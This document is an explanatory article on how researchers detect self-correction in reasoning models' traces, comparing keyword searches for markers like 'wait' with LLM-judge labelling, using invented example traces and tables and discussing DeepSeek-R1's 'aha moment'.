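# Keyword and semantic judging of self-correction in reasoning models

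## Reasoning traces, self-correction and the two ways of detecting it

A language model self-corrects when it replaces an error in its own output with something correct, without outside help. Researchers detect self-correction in two ways. A keyword rule searches the output for markers, which are words or phrases such as "wait", "recheck" or "I made a mistake", and reports a self-correction when it finds one. Semantic judging checks whether the text corrects an earlier claim, whatever words it uses. Researchers usually prompt a second language model, called the judge, to decide this. The two methods can give very different counts on the same outputs, especially for reasoning models, whose outputs contain many markers.

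### What a reasoning model writes and what readers see

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in training to write out its reasoning at length before giving a final answer. This reasoning is called the trace, the model's thinking or its chain of thought. The boundary between the trace and the answer is often explicit. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, prompting it to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Half of the reward depended on that format and half on whether the final answer was right. The reasoning steps themselves were not scored, so the model could make a mistake in the trace, correct it and still earn the full reward.

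Readers cannot always see self-correction in a model's trace. DeepSeek released its models' weights, so anyone who runs them can read the raw trace. Other developers show a summary of the trace or only the final answer. A summary can omit a correction, or keep it but drop the word that marked it, so self-correction rates from summaries are not comparable with rates from raw traces. The measured rate also depends on which part of the output an evaluator gives the judge. For two benchmarks of open-ended writing, DeepSeek-AI gave the judge only the closing summary of each output, to keep length from biasing its verdict. That is sensible for grading answers, but a judge looking for self-correction would miss any that occurred in the trace.

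### From reviewed answers to the "aha moment"

Earlier studies asked a model to review its own answer and scored both versions against the key, so they did not need to search for corrections. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a question, critique its answer, and answer again using the critique. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. It rose to 97.5% only when the experimenters used the answer key to stop the review once the answer was right, which is not possible in ordinary use. In a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found that several earlier studies reporting success had relied on such help. Others had used a needlessly weak first prompt, which made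 the first answer easy to improve.

Before-and-after scoring sorts every question into one of four bins: wrong to right, right to wrong, right both times and wrong both times. Net accuracy can hide nearly all of these changes. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks. When the model reviewed its work, 12.75% of all answers went from wrong to right and 13.25% went from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by only half a point even though 26% of answers had changed. Results also vary a lot by task. On logic formulas, where a proposed solution is easy to check, Mistral Large fixed 32.5% of all answers and broke 2.1%. That test used a shorter review, without the separate written critique used on BBEH.

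The method works less well on models that already review their work as they write. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found that extra rounds of correction brought reasoning models little overall, although one of them, QwQ, improved on most datasets. They attribute the lack of improvement in DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, to correction already built into its first output. If they are right, the corrections of interest happen before the model gives its first answer, so there is no earlier answer to score.

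The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) drew attention to these inner corrections in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had only learned to continue text. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. Training used no human-written solutions as examples, and the prompt didn't ask for reflection (any passage in which a model examines its own earlier reasoning). Yet partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and then started the problem again. DeepSeek presented this as the model learning to re-evaluate its initial approach and give a problem more thinking time.

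That excerpt was the only evidence given in the "aha moment" passage of the first version. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The lines shown before "wait" correctly square both sides, isolate the inner root and square again. The lines after it begin by squaring both sides again. DeepSeek cut some of the text before "wait" and ended the excerpt before any answer, so the missing text may contain an error. The excerpt shows the model reflecting, but it doesn't show a wrong claim being replaced by a right one.

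The revised version added counts of reflective words. Three experts each proposed words and merged them into a list of ten, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "however". DeepSeek-AI report that the total count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The revised text describes the aha moment as a sudden increase in the use of "wait".

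The spike in "waits" coincides with a change in output length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and average response length jumped. The charts in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), plot raw frequencies, so an output twice as long could contain twice as many "waits" at an unchanged rate. Length may not explain the whole spike. A count per thousand tokens would separate the effect of length from a change in rate, but it would still measure only vocabulary, not whether a claim changed.

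### One example of each detector

A keyword rule detects self-correction by searching an output for listed words, such as "wait", "recheck" and "mistake". In the output "7 × 8 = 54. Wait, 7 × 8 = 56.", it matches "wait" and correctly flags a self-correction. The rule takes little compute and anyone can rerun it. The idea behind it is also reasonable, since *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's traces, notes that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often signal reconsideration. *SRPO* (2025), a report on a training method, uses such a rule to count any response with a listed pattern as an "aha response", and takes the rising frequency of these patterns as proof that the model had developed "self-verification".

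The output "7 × 8 = 54, so the total is 64. Since 7 × 8 = 56, the total is 66." contains no marker, so the keyword rule misses the correction. A judge prompted to check whether the text replaces an earlier claim can detect it by comparing 54 with 56. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on open base models, used GPT-4o to label four behaviours in each response. One was backtracking, which the prompt described as identifying an error and explicitly revising the method used before. A judge costs more to run than a word search and also makes mistakes, and its labels depend on how the prompt defines a correction.

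Some detectors combine the two methods. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to look for mid-trace shifts in reasoning strategy, but recorded "no shift" for any trace that failed a preliminary search for cues. The arithmetic example just given would probably fail that search and be recorded as "no shift", regardless of how well GPT-4o could judge it.

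### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, a researcher needs outputs already known to contain or lack a self-correction, usually because people have read them carefully. The table gives invented results for a keyword rule on 100 outputs, 20 of which contain a real self-correction.

| | Contains a self-correction | Contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector reports one** | 18 (true positives) | 24 (false positives) | 42 |
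| **Detector reports none** | 2 (false negatives) | 56 (true negatives) | 58 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of outputs with a self-correction that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of outputs without a self-correction that it leaves unflagged, here 56 of 80, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that contain a self-correction, here 18 of 42, or 43%. Because the detector flags 42 of the 100 outputs, a researcher who published the raw count would report a self-correction rate of 42%, although the true rate is 20%.

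Precision depends on how common self-corrections are. If only 50 outputs in 1,000 contain one, the rule, with the same sensitivity and specificity, finds 45 of them and also flags 285 of the other 950. Precision drops to about 14%, and the reported rate is 33%. A model that corrects itself in 5% of outputs therefore looks only slightly worse than one that does so in 20%, with reported rates of 33% and 42%. Rates this low are plausible, since d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro detected shifts in 6.31% of more than a million traces.

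### What depends on the count

The most prominent claim is that reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to correct itself. A rising count of self-corrections supports this only if the count was low before training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 mathematics questions and found "Aha" and "wait" in its outputs before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero produced more self-reflection, but more self-reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the word "wait" back through pretraining, cites several other studies that found the behaviour in base models. It also cites opposing work, including a report that self-verification emerges during reinforcement learning at the trillion-parameter scale, but objects that this work leaves out how often the base model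 already used the marker. In the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a peer reviewer of the *Nature* paper said that conclusions about the models' inner workings were premature.

Comparisons between models are just as open to error. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro give two sets of shift rates for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on the same benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. In their text, "canonical" shifts appear in at most 0.25% of R1's traces and in 0.88% to 2.21% of GPT-4o's. Their summary table gives 4.96% for R1 and 2.51% for GPT-4o, which reverses the order. The text may use a stricter definition, as the word "canonical" suggests, and it covers one more sampling temperature than the table. The choice of questions also matters. According to *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), human-sounding traits in such outputs become more frequent as problems get harder,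 so a model tested on harder problems may look more reflective for that reason alone.

The count also affects money and computing time, because long traces are expensive and some engineers want to cut reflection that achieves nothing. NOWAIT, the method in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), stops a model from producing words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". Its list came from the most frequent words in 32 runs of one model on a mathematics competition. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) blocks "wait" only where the model gave the word a low probability, because reflections that merely affirm earlier content tend to begin with a low-probability "wait". The paper concedes that this may remove other reflections too, and reports that performance held up because the model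 found other ways to begin the necessary ones. Either method is safe to the extent that the blocked word was not leading to a real correction, which a keyword count cannot determine.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call a model's unaided correction of its own errors arguably more relevant to safety than correction with outside tools, since it implies that the model can reorganise its reasoning from its internal state alone. But in mathematics traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that they trained, outputs with a detected shift were right 14% of the time, compared with 33% for outputs without one. Harder problems may cause both the shifts and the errors, so this does not prove that shifting does harm, but it gives little reason to treat "wait" as a sign of recovery.

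Someone who relies on recovery also needs to know what share of its errors the model repairs, which a rate over all outputs does not give. In the results of Stav and colleagues for Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH, review fixed 12.75% of all answers, or about a fifth of those that were wrong at the start. It broke 13.25% of all answers, which was well over a third of those that had been right.

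## What counts as a self-correction

Stav and colleagues could tell a fix from a break because each question had two answers and a key to score them against. A single trace offers no such pair, so an evaluator needs a definition that works on individual claims. Four conditions make up such a definition:

1. An earlier claim in the output was wrong.
2. The text rejects or replaces that claim.
3. The replacement is right.
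4. Later steps or the final answer use the replacement.

Any passage that rejects or replaces an earlier claim is a revision, even if it makes things worse. A revision is a self-correction only if the old claim was wrong and the new one is right. A correction carries through to the answer if the rest of the output relies on the new claim. Counting revisions is enough to study whether a model ever changes course, but people who have to use the answer need corrections that carry through to it.

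### Four traces for 17 × 24

The invented traces below all add 17 × 20 = 340 to 17 × 4. The right answer is 408.

| Trace | Earlier claim wrong? | Text replaces it? | Replacement right? | Answer uses it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "17 × 4 = 58, total 398. Wait, 17 × 4 = 68, so 408." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Self-correction, carried through |
| (b) "17 × 4 = 68, total 408. Wait, let me check. Yes, 408." | No | No | – | – | Confirmatory check |
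| (c) "17 × 4 = 58. 340 + 68 = 408." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implicit correction, carried through |
| (d) "340 + 68 = 408. Wait, 17 × 4 = 58, so 398." | No | Yes | No | Yes | Harmful revision |

A keyword rule that looks for "wait" flags (a), (b) and (d). Only one of these is a real self-correction, and the rule misses the other real one among the examples.

Harmful revisions like (d) can outnumber corrections. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science problems, had five models without built-in reasoning review their own answers. The review made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model changed it because it mistakenly saw a fault in it. An evaluator who counted all 575 changes as self-corrections would be wrong about most of them.

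Trace (c) is the most disputable, because nothing in it shows that the model noticed the wrong product. Perhaps 58 was only a writing error, and the model would have added 68 in any case. The four conditions don't address this, because they concern what happens to a claim in the text, and a reader can't see the process behind it. An evaluator who wants evidence of noticing has to add a fifth condition, that the text acknowledges the error, which excludes (c).

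### Harder cases

A model can reject a value in its reasoning without correcting itself. In "Suppose 17 × 24 = 400. Then 400 ÷ 17 would be 24, but it is about 23.5, so no," the model tests 400 without asserting it, so there is no wrong claim to correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) addresses this case in its rule for labelling errors in 237 physics solutions by three frontier models. A step is an error if it commits to a false claim. Trying an approach and dropping it counts as exploration, but a false claim made along the way is still an error. For example, a solution that abandons conservation of energy after applying it contains an error only if it applied it incorrectly.

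People find this distinction hard to draw. In the pilot study for that work, six annotators labelled 18 solutions, and exploratory reasoning caused more disagreement than anything else they discussed. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step where the first error occurred. This makes self-correction labels uncertain too, because confirming that a passage fixed an error requires knowing what the error was. A correct final answer doesn't confirm a fix either, since 24 of the 154 solutions that reached one contained a reasoning error.

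Software that reads traces has the same difficulty. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) extracted the equations from each trace of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small and by now weak model, and tested them with algebra software. One score is the share of equations that are true. Hegde acknowledges that the parser can't distinguish asserted equations from hypothetical ones ("suppose x = 5") or retracted ones ("12 × 4 = 46 … no, 48"), so a false equation lowers the score even if the model later retracts it. Traces (a), (c) and (d) each contain one true and one false equation, so all three would score 50%, although two end at 408 and the other at 398.

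Another part of Hegde's system handles retractions better by converting the trace into a small program. It links each number to the earlier step that produced it, so a retracted result that no later step uses doesn't affect the program's output. This comes close to testing whether the answer uses the replacement. Hegde didn't measure how often retractions occur, and warns that models which correct themselves frequently would need a parser that recognises retractions.

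Switching from one sound method to another is not a self-correction. A trace for 17 × 24 might start with 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, then switch to 17 × 25 = 425 and subtract 17. The switch would count as a self-correction if the first method had relied on a false claim, such as "both numbers are even, so I can halve them", and the model dropped that method on finding that 17 is odd.

Published rubrics treat these switches differently. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to infer the best explanation for a set of facts, uses "backtracking" and "self-correction" as synonyms. Its judge counts how often the reasoning explicitly identifies an error or flaw and changes direction. Comparing two valid paths does not count, nor does a "however" without an acknowledged error. But its list of what counts includes a change of strategy midway and "Hold on, let me re-read the problem", both of which can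 occur when nothing is wrong. A judge that follows the list will probably count more self-corrections than a judge that follows the definition. It would also probably count (d), where the error identified in the text is imaginary.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, avoid some of this by labelling each act separately. They object that "reflection" can mean checking a result, finding the cause of an error, considering alternatives or actually changing strategy. They use 17 categories and put "branch changing" (leaving one line of reasoning for another) in a different group from "self-monitoring" (reviewing earlier work for errors). An analyst can therefore include or exclude changes of method, and a reader can see which they chose. But the self-monitoring label covers both (a) and (b), so it doesn't show whether a claim changed.

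Sometimes a model replaces one wrong answer with another: "17 × 4 = 58, total 398. Wait, 17 × 4 = 78, so 418." The model was right to reject 58, but 78 is also wrong, so this is a revision and not a self-correction. It needs its own label because it would count as a success in a study of error detection but a failure in a study of error repair. If a judge answers only "yes" or "no" to "did the model correct itself?", readers can't tell whether the answer refers to detection or repair.

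The last case is a correction that never reaches the answer. The trace replaces 398 with 408, but the answer printed after it is still 398. This counts as a self-correction because the trace replaced a wrong claim with a right one, even though it doesn't help someone who reads only the answer.

The judge prompt in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) excludes that case. It requires the solver to pursue a wrong approach or make a significant mistake, recognise the error, switch to a different approach, and reach the correct final answer. The researchers also ran it only on responses with correct answers. Trace (c) fails because the solver never recognises the error. Even (a) is doubtful on a strict reading, because the solver redoes one product but keeps the same approach. A real correction followed by an unrelated slip would fail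 too. These criteria are defensible for a study of how models recover on mathematics problems, but they will give a lower rate than judging individual claims, and the two rates are not comparable.

### Explicit and implicit correction

Trace (c) has neither a marker nor a remark about the mistake, but a trace can lack just one of these. For example, "17 × 4 is 68; the 58 above should be 68" plainly acknowledges the error but contains no word that a typical keyword list would include. For keyword rules, it is an implicit correction, meaning a self-correction without a marker, although any careful reader would call it open.

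*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025), a study that gave models faulty reasoning to continue from, uses the meaning of a model's output to decide what counts as reflection. Reflection is explicit when the model recognises and addresses the mistakes in what it writes. It is implicit when the model solves the task despite the faulty reasoning, without writing anything that identifies the error. Of the two, only explicit reflection can end in a wrong answer. Its rate therefore measures how often a model remarks on errors, and measuring how often the model repairs them requires a separate count.

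Implicit reflection in this sense includes, "by construction", every right answer that the classifier for explicit reflection doesn't flag. Essential AI's classifier, a prompted DeepSeek-V3, found between 61% and 76% of the explicit reflections that people had labelled, depending on the benchmark, so some answers counted as implicit reflection contain explicit reflection that it missed. In other cases, the model may have ignored the faulty text and solved the problem afresh. Essential AI argues that counting such answers as reflection fits the everyday sense of the word. A stricter test for a correction inside a model's own trace is whether the evaluator can identify both the old claim and the new one, such as 58 and 68 in (c). If the evaluator can't, a right answer after a doubtful start is weak evidence of correction.

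### Self-repair in human speech

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used "repair" rather than "correction" as their general term. "Correction" implies replacing something wrong with something right, while "repair" also covers a speaker searching for a forgotten name. Speakers sometimes made repairs without an audible error, as when one began to say "the bell rang" and restarted with "the doorbell rang", and they left some audible errors unrepaired. The paper also separates the start of a repair from its outcome, since a speaker can break off, try several times and give up. Common signs that a repair is starting, such as "uh", a cut-off word or a stretched sound, also occur where no repair follows. Likewise, "wait" in a reasoning model's trace is at best evidence that a repair has started.

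Levelt (1983) named the parts of a self-repair in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, after analysing 959 repairs by 53 Dutch-speaking adults describing patterns of coloured dots. In "Go from left again to, uh…, from pink again to blue", the faulty stretch, or reparandum, is "left". Next comes an editing phase, which may contain an editing term, here "uh". The repair proper is "from pink again to blue". In trace (a), the reparandum is "58", the editing term is "Wait" and the repair is "17 × 4 = 68, so 408". Trace (c) has a reparandum and a repair but no editing term.

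Levelt found no editing term in 42% of the repairs. Speakers used one in 62% of the repairs that fixed an error, but in only 28% of those that replaced an acceptable phrase with a more fitting one, such as "a blue spot, a blue disc". A change from "about 400" to "exactly 408" in a trace is a similar refinement, because "about 400" was true. A quarter of the repairs Levelt studied were covert, meaning the speaker hesitated or repeated a word but changed nothing. These resemble (b) in outcome, although in speech nobody can tell what the speaker was checking.

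Only 42% of the repairs fixed an error. As a rough estimate from Levelt's percentages, about 44% of the repairs flagged by a rule based on editing terms would be error repairs, and the rule would miss 38% of the error repairs in this collection. This estimate covers only passages that Levelt had already classed as repairs. Even two trained judges initially agreed on the type of repair in only 73% of cases.

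The parallel is limited to form. Levelt's speakers knew what they meant to say, so an error was usually a mismatch between the word and the intention, whereas a claim in a trace is wrong if it is false. Chen and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own categories, which they took from accounts of human thought but use only to describe visible behaviour.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) builds a structure like Levelt's into its training method. Each step of a trace is a solution step, an error-detection step or a fixed step. The error-detection step explicitly marks the previous step as incorrect, and the fixed step replaces that step. This makes corrections easy to locate, but the format cannot represent a silent repair like (c).

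Research on conversation also helps clarify the requirement that a self-correction happen without outside help. Schegloff and colleagues distinguish who starts a repair from who completes it. In one of their examples, a man answers "Yeah" when someone asks whether Al is here today. Another speaker asks "He is?", and the man changes his answer to "Well he was." He made the repair himself, but someone else started it. A model is in the same position when a user asks "are you sure?", when an experimenter asks for a review, or when experimenters add "Wait," to the end of its faulty reasoning and have it continue, as Essential AI did. Such tests measure whether a model can repair an error once prompted to look again, but not how often it would look again unprompted.

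### What a rate counts

Two researchers who agree on every label can report very different self-correction rates because they count different things. Suppose a model answers two questions five times each, and every output has 100 steps. One output contains four corrections, each of which takes a single step and includes two markers. The other nine outputs contain neither corrections nor markers.

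| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 8 in 10 outputs | 0.8 per output |
| Correction | 4 in 10 outputs | 0.4 per output |
| Step | 4 of 1,000 steps | 0.4% |
| Output with at least one correction | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Question with at least one correction | 1 of 2 | 50% |

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of how well vision-language models follow a path through an image, defines "self-correction frequency" as the average number of markers per reasoning trace, so the "Wait, wait. Wait." in DeepSeek's aha moment would add three. The list of markers differs from model to model. For Kimi-K3 it includes "hmm" and "need check". For Gemini 3 Flash, which shows only a summary of its reasoning, the researchers counted bold headings with words such as "revisit" or "fix". Differences in frequency between models may therefore reflect the lists as much as the models' behavior.

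The rate of self-correction per step depends on how a trace is divided into steps. Chen and colleagues treat each paragraph as a step, and 82.2% of these paragraphs received exactly one label. When they split a sample of 100 traces by sentence instead, they got about 1.63 times as many units. If a trace has 100 paragraphs and five contain a self-correction, the rate is 5%. At that ratio, the same trace would have about 163 sentences, and if each of the five paragraphs has one corrective sentence, the rate would be about 3%.

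The share of outputs with at least one correction is easier to interpret, but it rises with length, so a model with longer traces can seem to self-correct far more than another model with the same rate per step. The 931 traces that Chen and colleagues collected on AIME, a mathematics competition, averaged about 190 steps. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of containing a correction, about 61% of 190-step traces would contain at least one, compared with 22% of 50-step traces.

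All of these rates leave out uncorrected errors, which a search for corrections can't find. Levelt counted about one repair for every three descriptions, but speakers leave roughly half of their speech errors unrepaired.

When self-corrections are counted by question, the rate depends on the number of attempts. If 10% of outputs contain a correction and the outputs are independent, 57% of questions will have at least one after eight attempts each. In practice the outputs aren't independent, because a hard question tends to cause trouble on every attempt. Yeadon and colleagues, who had three solutions to each of 79 questions, therefore estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their solutions. Treating the 237 solutions as independent would have made the results look more precise than they were.

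## How keyword rules work and what they miss

Whatever unit a researcher counts in, the count needs a detector. The cheapest is a keyword rule, which has four steps:

1. Choose a list of markers.
2. Normalise the text, for example by putting it all in lower case.
3. Search the text for each marker.
4. Flag every output that contains a match, or count the matches.

The rule never compares one claim with another, so what it measures depends on small decisions at each step.

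### From a word list to a number

Some researchers write the keyword list themselves, as three experts did for *DeepSeek-R1*. Others take it from a model's outputs. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* does this to choose which words to block. Its list would make a poor detector because it includes "now", "other" and "any", which appear in almost every long text.

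A keyword rule can miss most uses of a word if it doesn't normalise punctuation. *Pensez* (2025), a report on a French-English reasoning model, counts "wait,", "wait." and "wait" separately. They occur 2,504, 14 and 37 times in outputs from the DeepSeek model used for comparison, so a rule that accepted only the bare word would find 37 of the 2,555 uses. *CODA* (2026), a method for adjusting how long a model reasons, lists both the hyphenated "double-check" and "double check" because a search for one form misses the other.

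A keyword search can match either whole words or any string of letters. String matching catches "reconsidered" when the list has "reconsider", but it also finds "but" in "distribution". In the word-blocking method, "Ohio" had to be removed by hand because it contains "oh". Whole-word matching avoids these false matches but misses "rechecking" if the list has only "recheck".

The last step is either to flag responses that contain a listed word or to count how often the words occur. The choice can matter a great deal, since *Inherited, Not Invented* mentions a single solution in which the model OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 36 times. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (2025) tracks 15 words during training and argues that their frequency is not enough. It also measures the share of responses that contain a listed word and compares the accuracy of responses with and without one. Even these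 figures need careful interpretation. In *Pensez*'s outputs, 1,830 of the 2,101 occurrences of "wait," came from wrong answers, but this could be because the problems were harder or because a few outputs repeated themselves until they ran out of space.

### How much depends on the list

*SRPO* has the broadest list here, with patterns in three groups: rechecking ("recheck", "rethink"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe", "aha") and exploring ("another way", "hold on"). *CODA* uses 17 terms, including "yet" and "verify". *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses 17, and *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses four. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) uses 15 and leaves out "wait".

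| List | Size | Has "wait"? | Other broad terms | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | 15 | No | – | Responses |
| Zhu and colleagues | 17 | Yes | "try again" | Outputs |
| *CODA* | 17 | Yes | "yet", "verify" | Responses |
| *SRPO* | Three groups | Yes | "but", "maybe" | Responses |
| Yan and colleagues | 4 | Yes | "alternatively" | Steps |

On the four invented traces for 17 × 24, the true rate is 50%, but every list with "wait" gives 75%. The list without "wait" gives zero because it avoids both false positives but misses both corrections. Other words also cause false positives. For example, *CODA*'s list flags "We have not yet used the fact that x is positive, but we will need it" for "yet", and *SRPO*'s flags it for "but", although the sentence contains no reflection.

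A long list can also depend almost entirely on one word. Zhu and colleagues tested their list on 500 mathematics problems with a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and "wait" made up about 97.2% of the detections. They present this test as validating the method, but it doesn't show how many of those "waits" began a reflection, let alone a correction.

Their rule flagged almost 100% of the distilled model's outputs, so it couldn't separate the outputs with a correction from those without. It flagged only about 0.6% of outputs from Qwen2.5, the pretrained model that the distilled model was built on. The example printed for Qwen2.5 is a numbered solution whose eighth step begins with "Reconsider", which could be a correction or just the next step in a plan.

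Zhu and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5 the distilled model's reasoning up to the point where the distilled model wrote "wait". Reflection rose to 18.6%, which they take as evidence of a hidden capacity. They may be right, but because reflection is measured by a marker, the rise could also occur if Qwen2.5 simply continued the text in the same style, including the word "wait".

More specific phrases give better evidence. *Reflective Recovery* (2026), which trains models to learn from their mistakes, found "I was wrong" 88 times in its model's traces on a mathematics competition and 60 times in a baseline's. "Reconsider" appeared 66 times in its model's traces and 29 times in the baseline's, while both models used "let me double-check" about equally often. The paper concludes that its model can monitor its reasoning and recover from errors. "I was wrong" asserts an error, but a model can write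 it about a right answer, as in (d), and a model that makes more mistakes has more chances to write it.

### A keyword rule and a judge on the same outputs

Liu and colleagues left out "wait" because they were studying base models, whose responses often wander off topic. They found that "wait" and "try again" often caused false positives in such text. They kept terms that strongly indicate reflection, such as "recheck", "reconsider", "think again" and "go over the steps". They then searched 40,000 responses to 500 questions, with eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures (settings for how random the output is).

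Vocabulary differed by model family. Qwen2.5 models tended to use "check again", "double-check", "re-evaluate" and several similar terms. The DeepSeek models never used "re-evaluate", "re-examine" or "verify again" in their responses. Llama models often used "think again". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data explain this. A fixed keyword list can make one family look more reflective than another merely because the list contains more of that family's phrases.

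Their own examples show how much a strict keyword list misses. They present excerpts from three DeepSeek-V3-Base responses as "aha moments". One contains "Aha!", another "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and the third "We should verify the problem conditions again". None of the excerpts contains a term from the list. The listed term "verify again" doesn't match the third excerpt because other words separate "verify" from "again".

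The strict list still produced false positives. One problem was to find the smallest positive multiple of 23 that is 4 more than a multiple of 89. The response included a plan to try values of k in turn: "If not, increase k and check again." The phrase "check again" matches the list, but here it means testing the next value of k rather than re-examining an earlier claim.

To filter out such cases, and to catch reflection without a listed word, Liu and colleagues added a judge, GPT-4o-mini. Their prompt gave it four categories:

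- 0: off-topic or incoherent text
- 1: an attempt to answer without self-reflection
- 2: self-reflection at any level
- 3: nothing but Python code

Category 2 covered the explicit keywords listed in the prompt and implicit behaviour such as revisiting the solution, questioning assumptions or considering another approach. The judge had to choose this category whenever any reflection was present, whether or not the answer was right, so the category included confirmatory checks as well as corrections.

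The judge also made errors. In one case, a model was asked for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. It started from 496, noted that 496 is not a multiple of 3, and moved to 492, which is. The judge labelled this self-reflection. Liu and colleagues disagree, and the definition in the previous section supports them, because the model was testing 496 as a candidate and never claimed it was the answer. The keyword rule does not flag this response.

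Liu and colleagues combined the two detectors in what they call cross-validation, since each could remove some of the other's false positives. The combined count seems to include only responses that both detectors flag. Suppose the rule finds 60% of reflections and the judge 80%, and each wrongly flags 10% of the other responses. If their errors are independent, requiring both flags cuts the false positive rate to 1% but finds only 48% of reflections. It also discards every implicit reflection, although catching those was one reason for adding the judge. The errors probably aren't independent, however, because the prompt gave the judge the same keywords that the rule used.

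Keeping false positives low was important because a question counted as showing self-reflection if at least one of its eight responses did. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of responses without self-reflection, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags none of eight such responses is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. It would therefore wrongly flag about 34% of questions with no self-reflection in any response, or about 168 out of 500. With a 1% error rate per response, it would still wrongly flag about 8% of them.

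Like corrections, errors probably cluster by question. A question that prompts a search loop may produce "check again" in several of its eight responses. The false positive rate per question would then lie between 5% and 34%. A researcher can't convert the error rate per response into a rate per question without knowing how much the errors cluster.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether self-reflection was associated with more accurate answers. For each question on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

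Comparing responses to the same question rules out differences in question difficulty as an explanation for the result. But "no more accurate" includes ties, which will be common on questions the model nearly always gets right. Detection errors also put some responses in the wrong group, which usually makes a real difference look smaller. The result is therefore evidence against treating detected reflection as a sign of a right answer, but it doesn't show whether real corrections help. Liu and colleagues add that reflection might still help a model explore during training.

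### What the search misses

No keyword list can catch a silent correction such as (c). Other misses depend on the model's vocabulary. According to *Inherited, Not Invented*, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, but opens sentences with "but" 98.3 times and with "perhaps" 28.1 times. A search for "wait" would make this model look almost free of reflection. The same study covers 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, while "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in 17 of them. "Hmm", "hold on" and similar openers did not take its place. A keyword count would be near zero whether these models seldom correct themselves or do so silently.

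*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026), which presents a method for shortening reasoning traces, defends using a fixed keyword list. The paper derives its list from two distilled DeepSeek models, then looks up the most frequent reflection words in three other models, one of them built for finance. All three sets contain "wait", "but", "maybe", "check", "hmm" and "alternative", and the paper concludes that its triggers capture universal reflection behaviour. The overlap does suggest that a broad list will find something in many models. But most of the shared words are ambiguous, and a ranking of frequent words doesn't show how many reflections contain none of them.

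An English keyword list can miss every self-correction in a trace written in another language. In French, a model might write "attends" or "en fait" instead of "wait" or "actually". Translating the list helps only if the translation includes the phrases the model uses. Reasoning itself may also vary with language. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) tested QwQ-32B on mathematics problems in several languages and found less backtracking when the model reasoned in the language of the question than when it reasoned in English. With a keyword rule, nobody could tell that difference from one caused by gaps in the translated list.

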